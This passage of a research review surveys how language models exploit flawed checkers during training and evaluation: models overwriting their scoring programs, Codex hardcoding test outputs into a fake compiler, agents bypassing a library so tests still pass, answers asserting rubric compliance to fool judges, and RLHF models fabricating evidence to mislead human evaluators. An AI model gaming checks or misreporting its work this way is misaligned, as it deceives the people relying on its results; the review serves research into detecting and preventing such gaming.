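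False acceptances that the models could trigger were much worse. When the checker accepted approximate answers, it was passing nearly every answer after about 50 training steps. Since almost all answers then earned the same reward, learning stalled well below the level reached with the perfect checker.

The two trigger words had very different effects because the models solved problems differently depending on which word they used. With the polite word, they still did the arithmetic properly, so accuracy stopped rising but did not collapse. With the word linked to code, they wrote imitation programs and made up the results. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether answers containing a trigger are better or worse than average before training. Rewarding a trigger leads to collapse if it is common at the start and its answers are worse than average. If such a trigger starts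 out rare, training on right answers usually makes it rarer still.

The same flaw can therefore be harmless for one model and disastrous for another. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote the word linked to code, so that flaw had no effect on it. The checker's error rate before training was also a poor predictor of how the models would turn out. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up worse. A one-sided error can reward a model for consistently guessing too high or too low.

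The main pattern held across three random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices made in training) and with a 32-billion-parameter model. The experiment shows what a learnable error can do, but because the flaws were artificial and the task was simple arithmetic, it doesn't show how many real checks contain such an error.

### Flaws in real checks

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes an experiment with errors that already existed in a set of unit tests. The researcher, Zhang, used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 of the problems with the original tests, and another with about 105 generated tests per problem. Zhang chose the main comparison and the criteria for judging it before running the experiment, and ran each version with five seeds.

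After 400 steps, the copy trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the other copy. On held-out problems graded with the larger test suite, it scored only 0.20 points lower, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on the difference. The share of accepted programs that were wrong did not grow even when Zhang doubled the length of training in two other model families, although the evidence from one family was too weak to rule out a modest rise. Untrained models already made the same mistakes, which suggests that training kept rewarding existing bugs rather than teaching the model to produce new ones.

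The difference on held-out problems is small, but both copies gained under three points from training, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a large part of the benefit. Better tests might matter more for a model that gains more from training.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied the logic benchmark mentioned earlier, in which models are supposed to work out a general rule for which trains go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". Models instead list the eastbound trains by name, which can still pass.

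The researchers trained two copies of the same model, one with the original checker and the other with a stricter checker that gave every train and car a new name before applying the rule. Renaming doesn't affect a general rule, but it makes a list of the old names fail. For the copy trained with the original checker, the gap between the two checkers' rewards opened partway through training, at about step 250 according to Gupta and Joshi, and kept growing. For the copy trained with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

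The two experiments probably had different results because listing names works on every train problem, so the model can earn rewards on all of them with one trick. In MBPP, each weak set of tests lets through its own bugs, and Zhang found no sign of a general trick. The models and tasks also differed, so this explanation is untested. Helff and colleagues used only one type of logic problem, but their result shows that once people understand a loophole, they can remove it by writing another rule, without using a model as a judge.

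The answer key can also be wrong. Zhu and Kang, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones that the model itself had produced. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, by 1.5 points at 10% and by 9.8 points at 100%.

Models can do even worse when they can overwrite the program that scores them. In an experiment by Wu and Tang, 99.9% of a small model's attempts ended up exploiting this access, and it solved only 1.2% of the programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues found that only two of eight models discovered such an exploit through reinforcement learning alone. They also trained six models before reinforcement learning on examples of which only 1.2% contained such behaviour. Two of those six then began exploiting the scoring program within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed.

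### Finding and repairing errors

Zhang's experiment suggests a way to find weak tests before training starts that takes little compute. An untrained model writes 16 programs for each problem, and the researcher counts those that pass the original tests but fail the larger suite. Problems with more of these programs tended to produce more undeserved rewards later, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would remove about half of the undeserved rewards. Some of those repairs would have to be made to the larger suite, because it also rejected some correct programs.

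Developers can use a trustworthy check occasionally if it takes too many resources to run at every step. Egashira and colleagues found that using the perfect checker on every tenth step restored most of the progress when learning would otherwise have stalled. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger they had learned from the faulty checker, and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

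*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes auditing some of the model's answers during training and using the results to correct the updates. It derives conditions under which this both reduces reward hacking and makes more answers correct. Its experiments include contextual bandits, which are simplified problems in which one choice doesn't affect the next. This is a start on the missing theory of learnable errors, but the method still depends on someone being able to tell which audited answers are right.

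Replacing a check with a more accurate one often improves training only slightly. Gupta and Joshi cite a judging model that was far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed answers but improved training by just 0.8 points. They found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false acceptances during training, each on one task or a few models. No repair they reviewed has been shown to work against every kind of error.

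### How far the results apply

The field relies heavily on Qwen models, some of which improve with almost any reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse. One possible explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, while a Llama model did so 3.8% of the time. Researchers who tested a faulty check only on this model and benchmark could easily conclude that the check worked well.

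Most of the experiments also use maths problems, which have short answers and reliable answer keys. Several important results come from a single seed. In one experiment with a judging model, training collapsed on five of ten seeds, so a single run would have had an even chance of missing the problem.

There is also little direct evidence on whether a rule-based checker gets worse while a model trains against it. Nearly all the measured error rates come from fixed sets of answers. Gupta and Joshi treat this decline as a hypothesis for checkers that use an answer key, because their main evidence comes from a checker that had no answer key and was tested outside training. Xu and colleagues re-marked answers throughout training, but they followed only two Qwen models of the same size and looked only for false rejections. Huang and colleagues found that recall was lower for stronger models than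 for weaker ones. Recall may also fall as a model improves within a single training run, but testing that would require measuring both false rejections and false acceptances repeatedly during the run.

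## Experiments across models: does capability increase gaming of checks?

Training experiments follow one model as it learns to exploit the errors in a check. To find out whether more capable systems game checks more often, researchers have to compare systems of different ability. Stronger models game checks more in some of these comparisons and less in others, partly because the studies measure different things under the same name.

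### Early reinforcement learning agents

In early 2022, researchers trained agents on hand-written rewards that only approximated the true goal. They varied the agents' capability by changing model size, action precision, observation noise and training length. More capable agents often earned more of the hand-written reward while doing worse at the true goal.

In some cases, an agent's behaviour changed qualitatively at a certain level of capability, and its true reward fell sharply. Someone who had tested the reward only on weaker agents would have had little warning of this.

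These agents trained on the flawed reward, so greater capability made them better at maximising it. Deployed language models, however, often face checks they never trained on, and whether they game those checks depends on what they learned in earlier training.

### Before and after reasoning training

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests fully trained language models in eight settings where an unintended action scores well. In one setting, the model must save answers to several tasks, but the file describing one task is empty. The scoring program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format, so the model can score well by making up an answer to the missing task. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Two more settings use programming problems in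 which one of the tests requires the wrong output.

In the customer service setting, the model is supposed to end each conversation by sending the customer a link for rating its performance. It might omit the link by mistake with any customer, so the researchers measured gaming as how much more often it omitted the link for angry customers than for friendly ones.

Every leading model in the experiments gamed the checks at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models least often.

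Four pairs of open models allowed a closer comparison, because the developer had made the second model in each pair from the first, using reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model gamed the checks more often in every pair, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was for OLMo 3, whose first model had already learned from text written by other reasoning models.

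Gaming rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. All the reasoning models had trained on maths and coding problems with programmatic checks, so they may have learned exploits there and carried them over. But the researchers could not tell how much of the increase came from such exploits and how much from the general style of reasoning the models learned in training. Some of the original models also struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than greater willingness.

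The evidence that longer reasoning by itself causes gaming is mixed. All six models that the researchers tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more effort reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with any amount of it.

The researchers tried two changes to the instructions. Telling models they could give up on impossible tasks greatly reduced gaming by those from OpenAI and xAI, but did not help with the others. Telling a model not to use the specific exploit reduced gaming by every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already rarely gamed the checks. The second change nearly eliminated the invalid sales but made less difference on the programming problems. Such an instruction is of limited use, because whoever writes it has to know the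 exploit in advance and could often fix the check instead.

### Visible and held-out tests in SpecBench

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite relationship with capability in *SpecBench*. Their benchmark has 30 tasks, each requiring a coding agent to build a whole program. In the researchers' own versions, the programs range from a parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, and repeatedly revises its program to pass the tests. The researchers then run held-out tests on the result.

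The visible tests cover one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. One task is to build a database that answers SQL queries. Visible tests check separately that the database can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might join a table of employees to a table of departments, group the employees by department and keep only some of the groups. One agent wrote separate code for each feature and passed every visible test. But its grouping code could not find columns from the joined table, and the program passed only 35% of the held-out tests. The researchers call the difference between the two pass rates, here 65 percentage points, the reward hacking gap.

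Models of all strengths passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, although no model's gap reached zero. The measure of strength was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, which is only a rough guide to programming ability.

The gap also grew with task size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points (28 in the paper's abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the researchers' version. The relationship is loose, with an R² of 0.21, where 1 would mean that length explained all the variation. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

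### Does the gap measure gaming?

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, reasoning that the specification already requires everything in the held-out tests. But ordinary bugs can also produce a gap. Suppose a program handles 95% of features correctly. If each visible test covers one feature, the program passes 95% of them. If each held-out test needs four features to work and the faults are independent, it passes 0.95⁴, or 81%, of those, leaving a gap of 14 points. With eight features per held-out test, it passes 66% and the gap is 29 points. Larger programs have more parts that must work together, so the gap could grow with program length without any gaming.

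The link with capability has a similar explanation. Because almost every program passes nearly all the visible tests, the gap is roughly the share of held-out tests that the program fails. Smaller gaps for stronger models therefore mainly show that these models write better programs. A small gap alone doesn't show that a program is good, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

The researchers also read some of the programs, which gives better evidence of gaming. On the C compiler task, OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up the answers in this table, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure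 chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features did not work together or the program mishandled unusual cases. The researchers say the agent in the database example was not deliberately gaming the tests.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had used a different collection of over 900 test programs and had never optimised it for SpecBench, yet it had a gap of 14.5 points. It compiled nearly all valid programs correctly but accepted invalid ones, such as a program that assigns text to a numeric variable. The visible tests cover features such as arithmetic and pointers, whereas 61 of the 299 held-out tests check that the compiler rejects invalid code. They count this gap as reward hacking too, but a compiler can't have gamed visible tests that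 nobody used to develop it. A simpler explanation is that neither its developers' tests nor the visible ones covered invalid programs.

Giving agents visible tests that combine features had mixed results. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests the agents could do the work but had lacked feedback. The gap on the C compiler rose by 25 points. On several other tasks it hardly changed, probably because the combinations were hard to get right.

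New tests of single features would help distinguish gaming from incomplete work. A lookup table would fail these tests, while a genuine but incomplete program would pass most of them and fail mainly when features have to work together.

### When the tests pass but the product is wrong

Gaming can also leave no gap. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) tested two GitHub Copilot coding agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Both had to rebuild an interactive data table for web pages in a different programming framework from the original and deliver it as a library, a set of components that other programmers could reuse. Because a library does nothing visible by itself, the 222 tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use it.

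In six of the 18 runs, the agents could not run the tests. They wrote real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests when the researchers scored them afterwards. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but not the test code. Eleven of these runs produced libraries that passed 221 or 222 tests. In the remaining run, the agent never used the tests, and its library passed 161.

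The researchers then checked whether the demonstration page used the library for selecting, sorting, resizing and moving around the table. In seven of the 11 high-scoring runs, the page had its own code for at least one of these, and the library's version was unused or missing. One agent wrote no library and put everything in a single 1,758-line file.

To confirm this, the researchers disabled parts of the libraries and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In a Claude run where the page did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

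Instructions made some difference. In half of the 12 runs, the agents could use the tests but were told to treat them as a development aid, not as the goal. In all three of Claude's runs with these instructions, its pages used the library throughout. GPT-5.5 bypassed much of the library in both runs where it used the tests.

Ma and colleagues do not call this reward hacking, because a correct library would pass every test and the agents could not see how the tests worked. It would count under the broader definition of scoring well in a way the check's author did not intend. The tests did improve how the table behaved, but they could not show where the code was, and neither could more held-out tests of the page's behaviour. Finding the problem required a check that examined the library itself.

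The experiment shows that a higher test score can accompany a worse result on a requirement that the tests leave out. It used two models and three runs for each set of instructions, which is too few to show whether capability makes this more or less common.

### Why the comparisons disagree

One reason for the conflict is that a model that can game a check won't necessarily do so. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured success and gaming separately for 13 models on multi-step computer tasks. It used a set of rules to search each run's log for exploits, such as reading the scorer's private files, changing the scoring code or inventing intermediate results. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 had almost the same success rates, 88.5% and 87.9%, but the rules flagged no exploits by Claude, while o3's exploit rate was 11.8%. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploit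 rates works out at about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

Training is a likely cause of such differences. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero come from the same base model, but the developer trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero mainly with reinforcement learning. V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero had one of 13.9%, although their success rates differed by only 3.4 points. This agrees with the results for the pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, although one of those pairs also included DeepSeek-V3. Thaman cautions that V3 and R1-Zero differ in all their training after the base model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

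Differences between unrelated models reflect both ability and each developer's training choices. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) reports that more capable models generally cheat more on coding tasks that have no honest solution. The strongest, GPT-5, cheated 54% of the time on one set of these tasks. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so cheating does not always rise with ability.

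Another reason is that capability affects gaming in opposite directions. A stronger model can solve more tasks honestly, so it needs to cheat less often, but it also finds more exploits. The table gives an invented example in which a model looks for an exploit only after an honest attempt fails.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt fails | 60% | 20% |
| Model then finds an exploit | 30% | 90% |
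| Model uses an exploit it has found | 50% | 50% |
| Gaming on ordinary tasks | 9% | 9% |
| Gaming on impossible tasks | 15% | 45% |

The gaming rate is the product of the first three rows. On ordinary tasks, the two effects of capability cancel out. On impossible tasks, every honest attempt fails, so the models differ only in their ability to find exploits, and the stronger one games the checks three times as often. The calculation is simplified, because real models also take shortcuts on tasks they could solve honestly, but it shows how a benchmark of impossible tasks and a benchmark of solvable ones can rank the same two models differently.

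Thaman's results suggest that stronger models will game checks more if people give them harder work. Thaman made harder versions of the same tasks without adding new ways to cheat. The median number of tool calls in successful honest solutions rose from 12 to 23, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. It rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the second change is too small to be reliable alone. Exploit rates were also higher in longer chains of tasks, and rose most sharply at the fifth task, the first whose result the model could not check for itself.

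Thaman's evidence that task length encourages gaming is firmer than SpecBench's, because Thaman looked for exploits directly rather than inferring them from failed tests. A low gaming rate on today's tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well a check will hold up on longer ones.

How often models game a check also depends on the environment around it. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the scoring code and made the format checks stricter. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). These measures blocked known exploits, and a more capable model may find others.

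It is uncertain how far any of this applies to real use. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025 in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Based on only two studies, they rated the evidence on reward hacking "weakly plausible", meaning it points towards a risk but has important weaknesses. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to carry over to real use.

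### Separating capability from training method

An experiment to separate the effects of capability and training would start with base models of several sizes from the same family, all trained on the same data. Researchers would then train one copy of each model on correct worked solutions, a second by reinforcement learning with a carefully repaired check, and a third by reinforcement learning with a check that contains known errors.

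If gaming rose with model size under every training method, capability would be the likely cause. If it rose mainly in the copies trained on the faulty check, the cause would be that their training rewarded exploits. Comparing the copies trained on worked solutions with those trained on the repaired check would show whether reinforcement learning increases gaming even when it does not reward exploits.

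Reinforcement learning also makes models more capable, so the researchers would have to compare saved versions with equal success on held-out tests. They would need new tasks of different lengths, some impossible, and would have to inspect the work as well as score it. They should also run every task twice, once with ordinary instructions to measure how often the model games the check without being asked, and once with an instruction to exploit the check if possible, to measure its ability to do so.

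Outside researchers cannot do this with the leading commercial models because they have no access to the training, which Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues name as a limit on their own work. Open models would allow it at a smaller scale. Versions saved throughout training would also show whether gaming rises gradually or jumps at a threshold, as it did for some of the agents in 2022.

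## Experiments with expert rubrics, human reviewers and judging models

An expert-written rubric, unlike an answer key, needs a reader to decide which criteria an answer meets. In training, that reader is usually a judging model. The check can fail because the rubric leaves something out or because the judge misapplies it, and the two faults need different fixes.

### From expert judgement to points

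HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each rubric criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer's score is its total points divided by the sum of the positive points available.

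In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) work through one item using an answer from their own company's medical assistant. In it, a clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia, a clotting disorder, has a large bleed into a joint. The patient has received clotting factor, but their blood pressure is still falling.

| Criterion | Points if met | Points for this answer |
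|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, which counts as zero. Telling the clinician to call for help is worth 20 points, so the same answer would have scored 17 out of 25, or 68%, if it had opened with that instruction.

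### How well physicians agree

A rubric gives consistent scores only if different readers agree on which criteria an answer meets. To test this, 186 of the physicians made 60,896 judgements, each on whether one answer met one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, with typically two physicians judging each case. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split over borderline ones. Missing information in the question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer questions would reduce disagreement only a little,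 because missing information explains about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

GPT-4.1, the model that marks HealthBench answers, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) rechecked this on 3,000 graded examples. On a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.71 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.68 against one another. This supports using the model to mark answers in bulk. But the physicians' judgements cover only 34 criteria that recur across conversations, while the questions in the study have 41,180 criteria in total, most of them specific to one question.

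Judging models can also agree with each other and still differ from physicians. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, three judging models marked the same answers, and their average scores differed by less than 3%. Physicians using the same rubrics gave scores about 7 points higher, mainly because they were more willing to accept that an answer met a positive criterion.

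### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubric scores in four main runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each subject, one run took its rewards from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other from a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different developers marked answers with the same rubrics but was not used in training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

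Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected, weighting each criterion by its points. For example, if the judge newly credited criteria worth 100 points and all three panel members rejected criteria worth 39 of those points, the share was 39%.

During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak medical judge and from 63% to 75% with the weak science judge. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger Qwen models, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, were no safer, as the share still rose by about 25 points under the weak medical judge.

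The 65% share covers only new credit, so it does not mean that most of the model's total score was false. The share can also rise because a model runs out of genuine improvements. Separate measurements show that the model stopped improving and then got slightly worse. With the weak medical judge in training, the panel's score for the model rose from 25% to 38% by step 250 and fell to 36% by step 450, although the judge's own scores showed no decline. The model's HealthBench score peaked at 29.3% and fell to 27.7%, whereas the model trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%.

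Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied content as stated, or accepted anything on the right topic. Physicians also disagree about some of these cases. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compares two groups of physicians on 82,500 shared decisions. Their sharpest disagreements were often about plausible answers that omitted details such as emergency thresholds.

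Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with human experts on a separate set of answers. The strong judge scored 80 and the panel members scored 79 to 81 on a measure like the one Agnoli and colleagues used, but out of 100. The weak judge scored only four to six points less than the strong one, yet it was far easier to exploit in training. The panel's unanimity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine leading judging models overlap so much that the models amount to about two independent votes. Mahmoud and colleagues also used a single random seed for each training run.

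A panel of leading models is expensive, so the researchers tested a warning sign that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure the probability it assigns to the same answers without the rubric. That probability rises as the model learns to follow the rubric's instructions without being shown them. In all four runs, the measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, so developers could use it to judge roughly when to stop training.

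Judging models sometimes miss much cruder failures. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that learned to write instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. In a response about why solid-state drives do not need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a numerical example but gave none, and the judging model scored it 30 out of 30. A copy of the model given a different first stage of training rarely did this, even with the same judge.

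In another run, the model increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria. The researchers then told the judge to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text for each criterion. The average score on 4,096 answers fell from 83% to 42%, and checking the quotations lowered it to 40%. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a testbed for such failures, in which researchers plant known biases in a judge and observe how a model exploits them during training.

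### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

The haemophilia item shows how a misread rubric differs from an incomplete one. If a judge awards the eight points for dosing to an answer that discusses doses without giving one, it has misread the rubric, and a better judge would fix the problem. But the criterion does not require the dose to be right, so a judge that awards the points for a specific but dangerous dose has applied it as written, and only a change to the rubric would fix that.

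To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers with those of the model trained with the strong medical judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long. On a seven-point scale, the panel without the rubric rated them 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a reminder to see a doctor, while only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. The researchers found that answers grew longer and contained more false claims as they met more of the criteria for inclusion, though this correlation does not prove that the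 rubrics caused the change.

The 78.4% figure also depends on the instructions the panel received instead of the rubric. The panel was told to rate conciseness and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, so it was in effect applying a different, more general rubric. The panel also consisted of models, and no physicians' preferences support the result.

The training rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection generated automatically rather than written by experts. The conflict was milder on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and avoiding faults. On prompts where the panel reached a majority both with and without the rubric, it preferred the trained model 68% of the time when it had the rubric and the original model 57% of the time when it did not. The model had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so these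 results do not show what effect training on them would have.

Penalizing specific errors is one possible remedy. It catches real faults that experts foresee, but no rubric can name every false claim in advance. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to mark Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Where a rubric named a particular false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained it.

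### People as checkers

Training produces too many answers for experts to read them all. Each of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs generated about a million answers, because it went through 12,519 questions five times and produced 16 answers to each question every time. At three minutes per answer, marking one run would take about 50,000 hours. Developers therefore often collect a smaller number of human judgments and train a reward model to imitate them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

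In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it and write their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

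| Task and source of the training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest unit tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after it was trained, although the outputs were barely more accurate. In one reading experiment, their error rate was 58.5%, worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on reading questions both times and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

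After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote convoluted code that passed the evaluators' three to five tests but failed others. Wen and colleagues had rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests available, instead of using human judgments directly, because they had noticed that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests. Training on this weak written check taught the model to get past people who relied on similar checks. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often.

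The models had only about seven billion parameters and are now old. Wen and colleagues also did not vary the evaluators' skill, so the error rates are weak evidence of how specialists with more time would perform. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit.

AI tools might help reviewers by breaking a task into parts, generating tests, criticising an answer or debating it. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such tools had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. A useful experiment would randomly assign experts to review the same outputs with or without help, and record false acceptances, false rejections and minutes spent. If it recorded only time, a tool could look good because reviewers were simply accepting its verdicts. The outputs should include some from a model trained to win approval,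 because ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot. The experiment should also check whether the tool and the model under review tend to miss the same errors.

### Rules and judging models on the same evidence

In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) compared written rules with judging models in network operations. In their system, AI agents change router settings, and a gate uses a dossier of readings from the routers to determine whether the job is complete.

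The researchers took six sound dossiers and made four altered versions of each. Every altered version had one defect: an outdated reading, output from a command that was not on the approved list, a reading that a later one contradicted, or a summary presented as raw router output. Two judging models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed each dossier three times. Both accepted all six sound dossiers and all 24 altered ones every time. A narrow rule-based checker accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected all 24 altered ones.

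The test favoured the rules that caught every defect, because the researchers had written them in advance for those four types of defect and did not show them to the judging models. A judging model given the rules might have done better. The gate's ordinary rules, which covered none of the four types, also passed all 24 altered dossiers, so written rules worked only when someone had foreseen the defect.

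Some defects also can't be detected from the text of a reading. In another test, the gate's rules rejected all 27 dossiers in which a reading came from the wrong router, belonged to a different record or was out of date. A check of the content alone accepted all 27, because each reading looked satisfactory. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from adding a judging model in their experiments, but they suggest that a fair test would use unfamiliar evidence for which nobody has an exact rule.

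### Choosing a checker

Exact rules are the best choice for faults that people can define in advance, such as an outdated reading or a quotation that does not appear in the answer, and persuasive writing has no effect on these rules. Judging models are more useful when meaning matters and wording can vary, as when checking whether an answer tells a clinician to call for help. If a judging model supplies training rewards, developers should have a stronger judge mark samples throughout the run, because a small difference in accuracy before training can become a large one during it.

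Experts are too slow to mark every answer, so their time is better spent writing criteria and penalties and closely examining samples of the answers. They should judge some of those samples without the rubric, because experts who mark only by the rubric can't find what it leaves out.

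## Audits of expert-written AI benchmarks

Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key or tests may hardly matter at first, but they can determine the results as models improve. Since mid-2025, developers and outside researchers have audited several of the best-known benchmarks, all written or screened by experts, and found errors in a large share of the items.

### Why errors matter more as scores rise

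Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, and a system never gives those wrong answers. Even a perfect system then scores only 95%. As with other false rejections, the wrong keys account for a larger share of the lost marks as the system improves: about a tenth when it is right half the time, a third when it is right 90% of the time, and 84% when it is right 99% of the time.

Averaging over many attempts doesn't correct for a wrong answer key, because correct answers to that question are marked wrong every time. A very high score is also a bad sign. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a system that scores 98% must have matched the wrong key on at least 3% of the questions, either by making the same mistake as the question's author or by having seen the key.

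Errors in a benchmark's answer key can reverse a ranking. If 5% of the key is wrong, a system that is right 99% of the time scores about 94.1%, and one that is right 97% of the time scores about 92.2%. If the weaker system has memorised half of the key's wrong answers, it gains 2.5 points and overtakes the better one.

### SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench, a model receives a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and must change the code to fix the bug. Hidden tests from the project programmers' own fix then check the result. In 2024, 93 developers screened 1,699 of these tasks. According to *Veritas*, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the remaining tasks.

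Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out why. It covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

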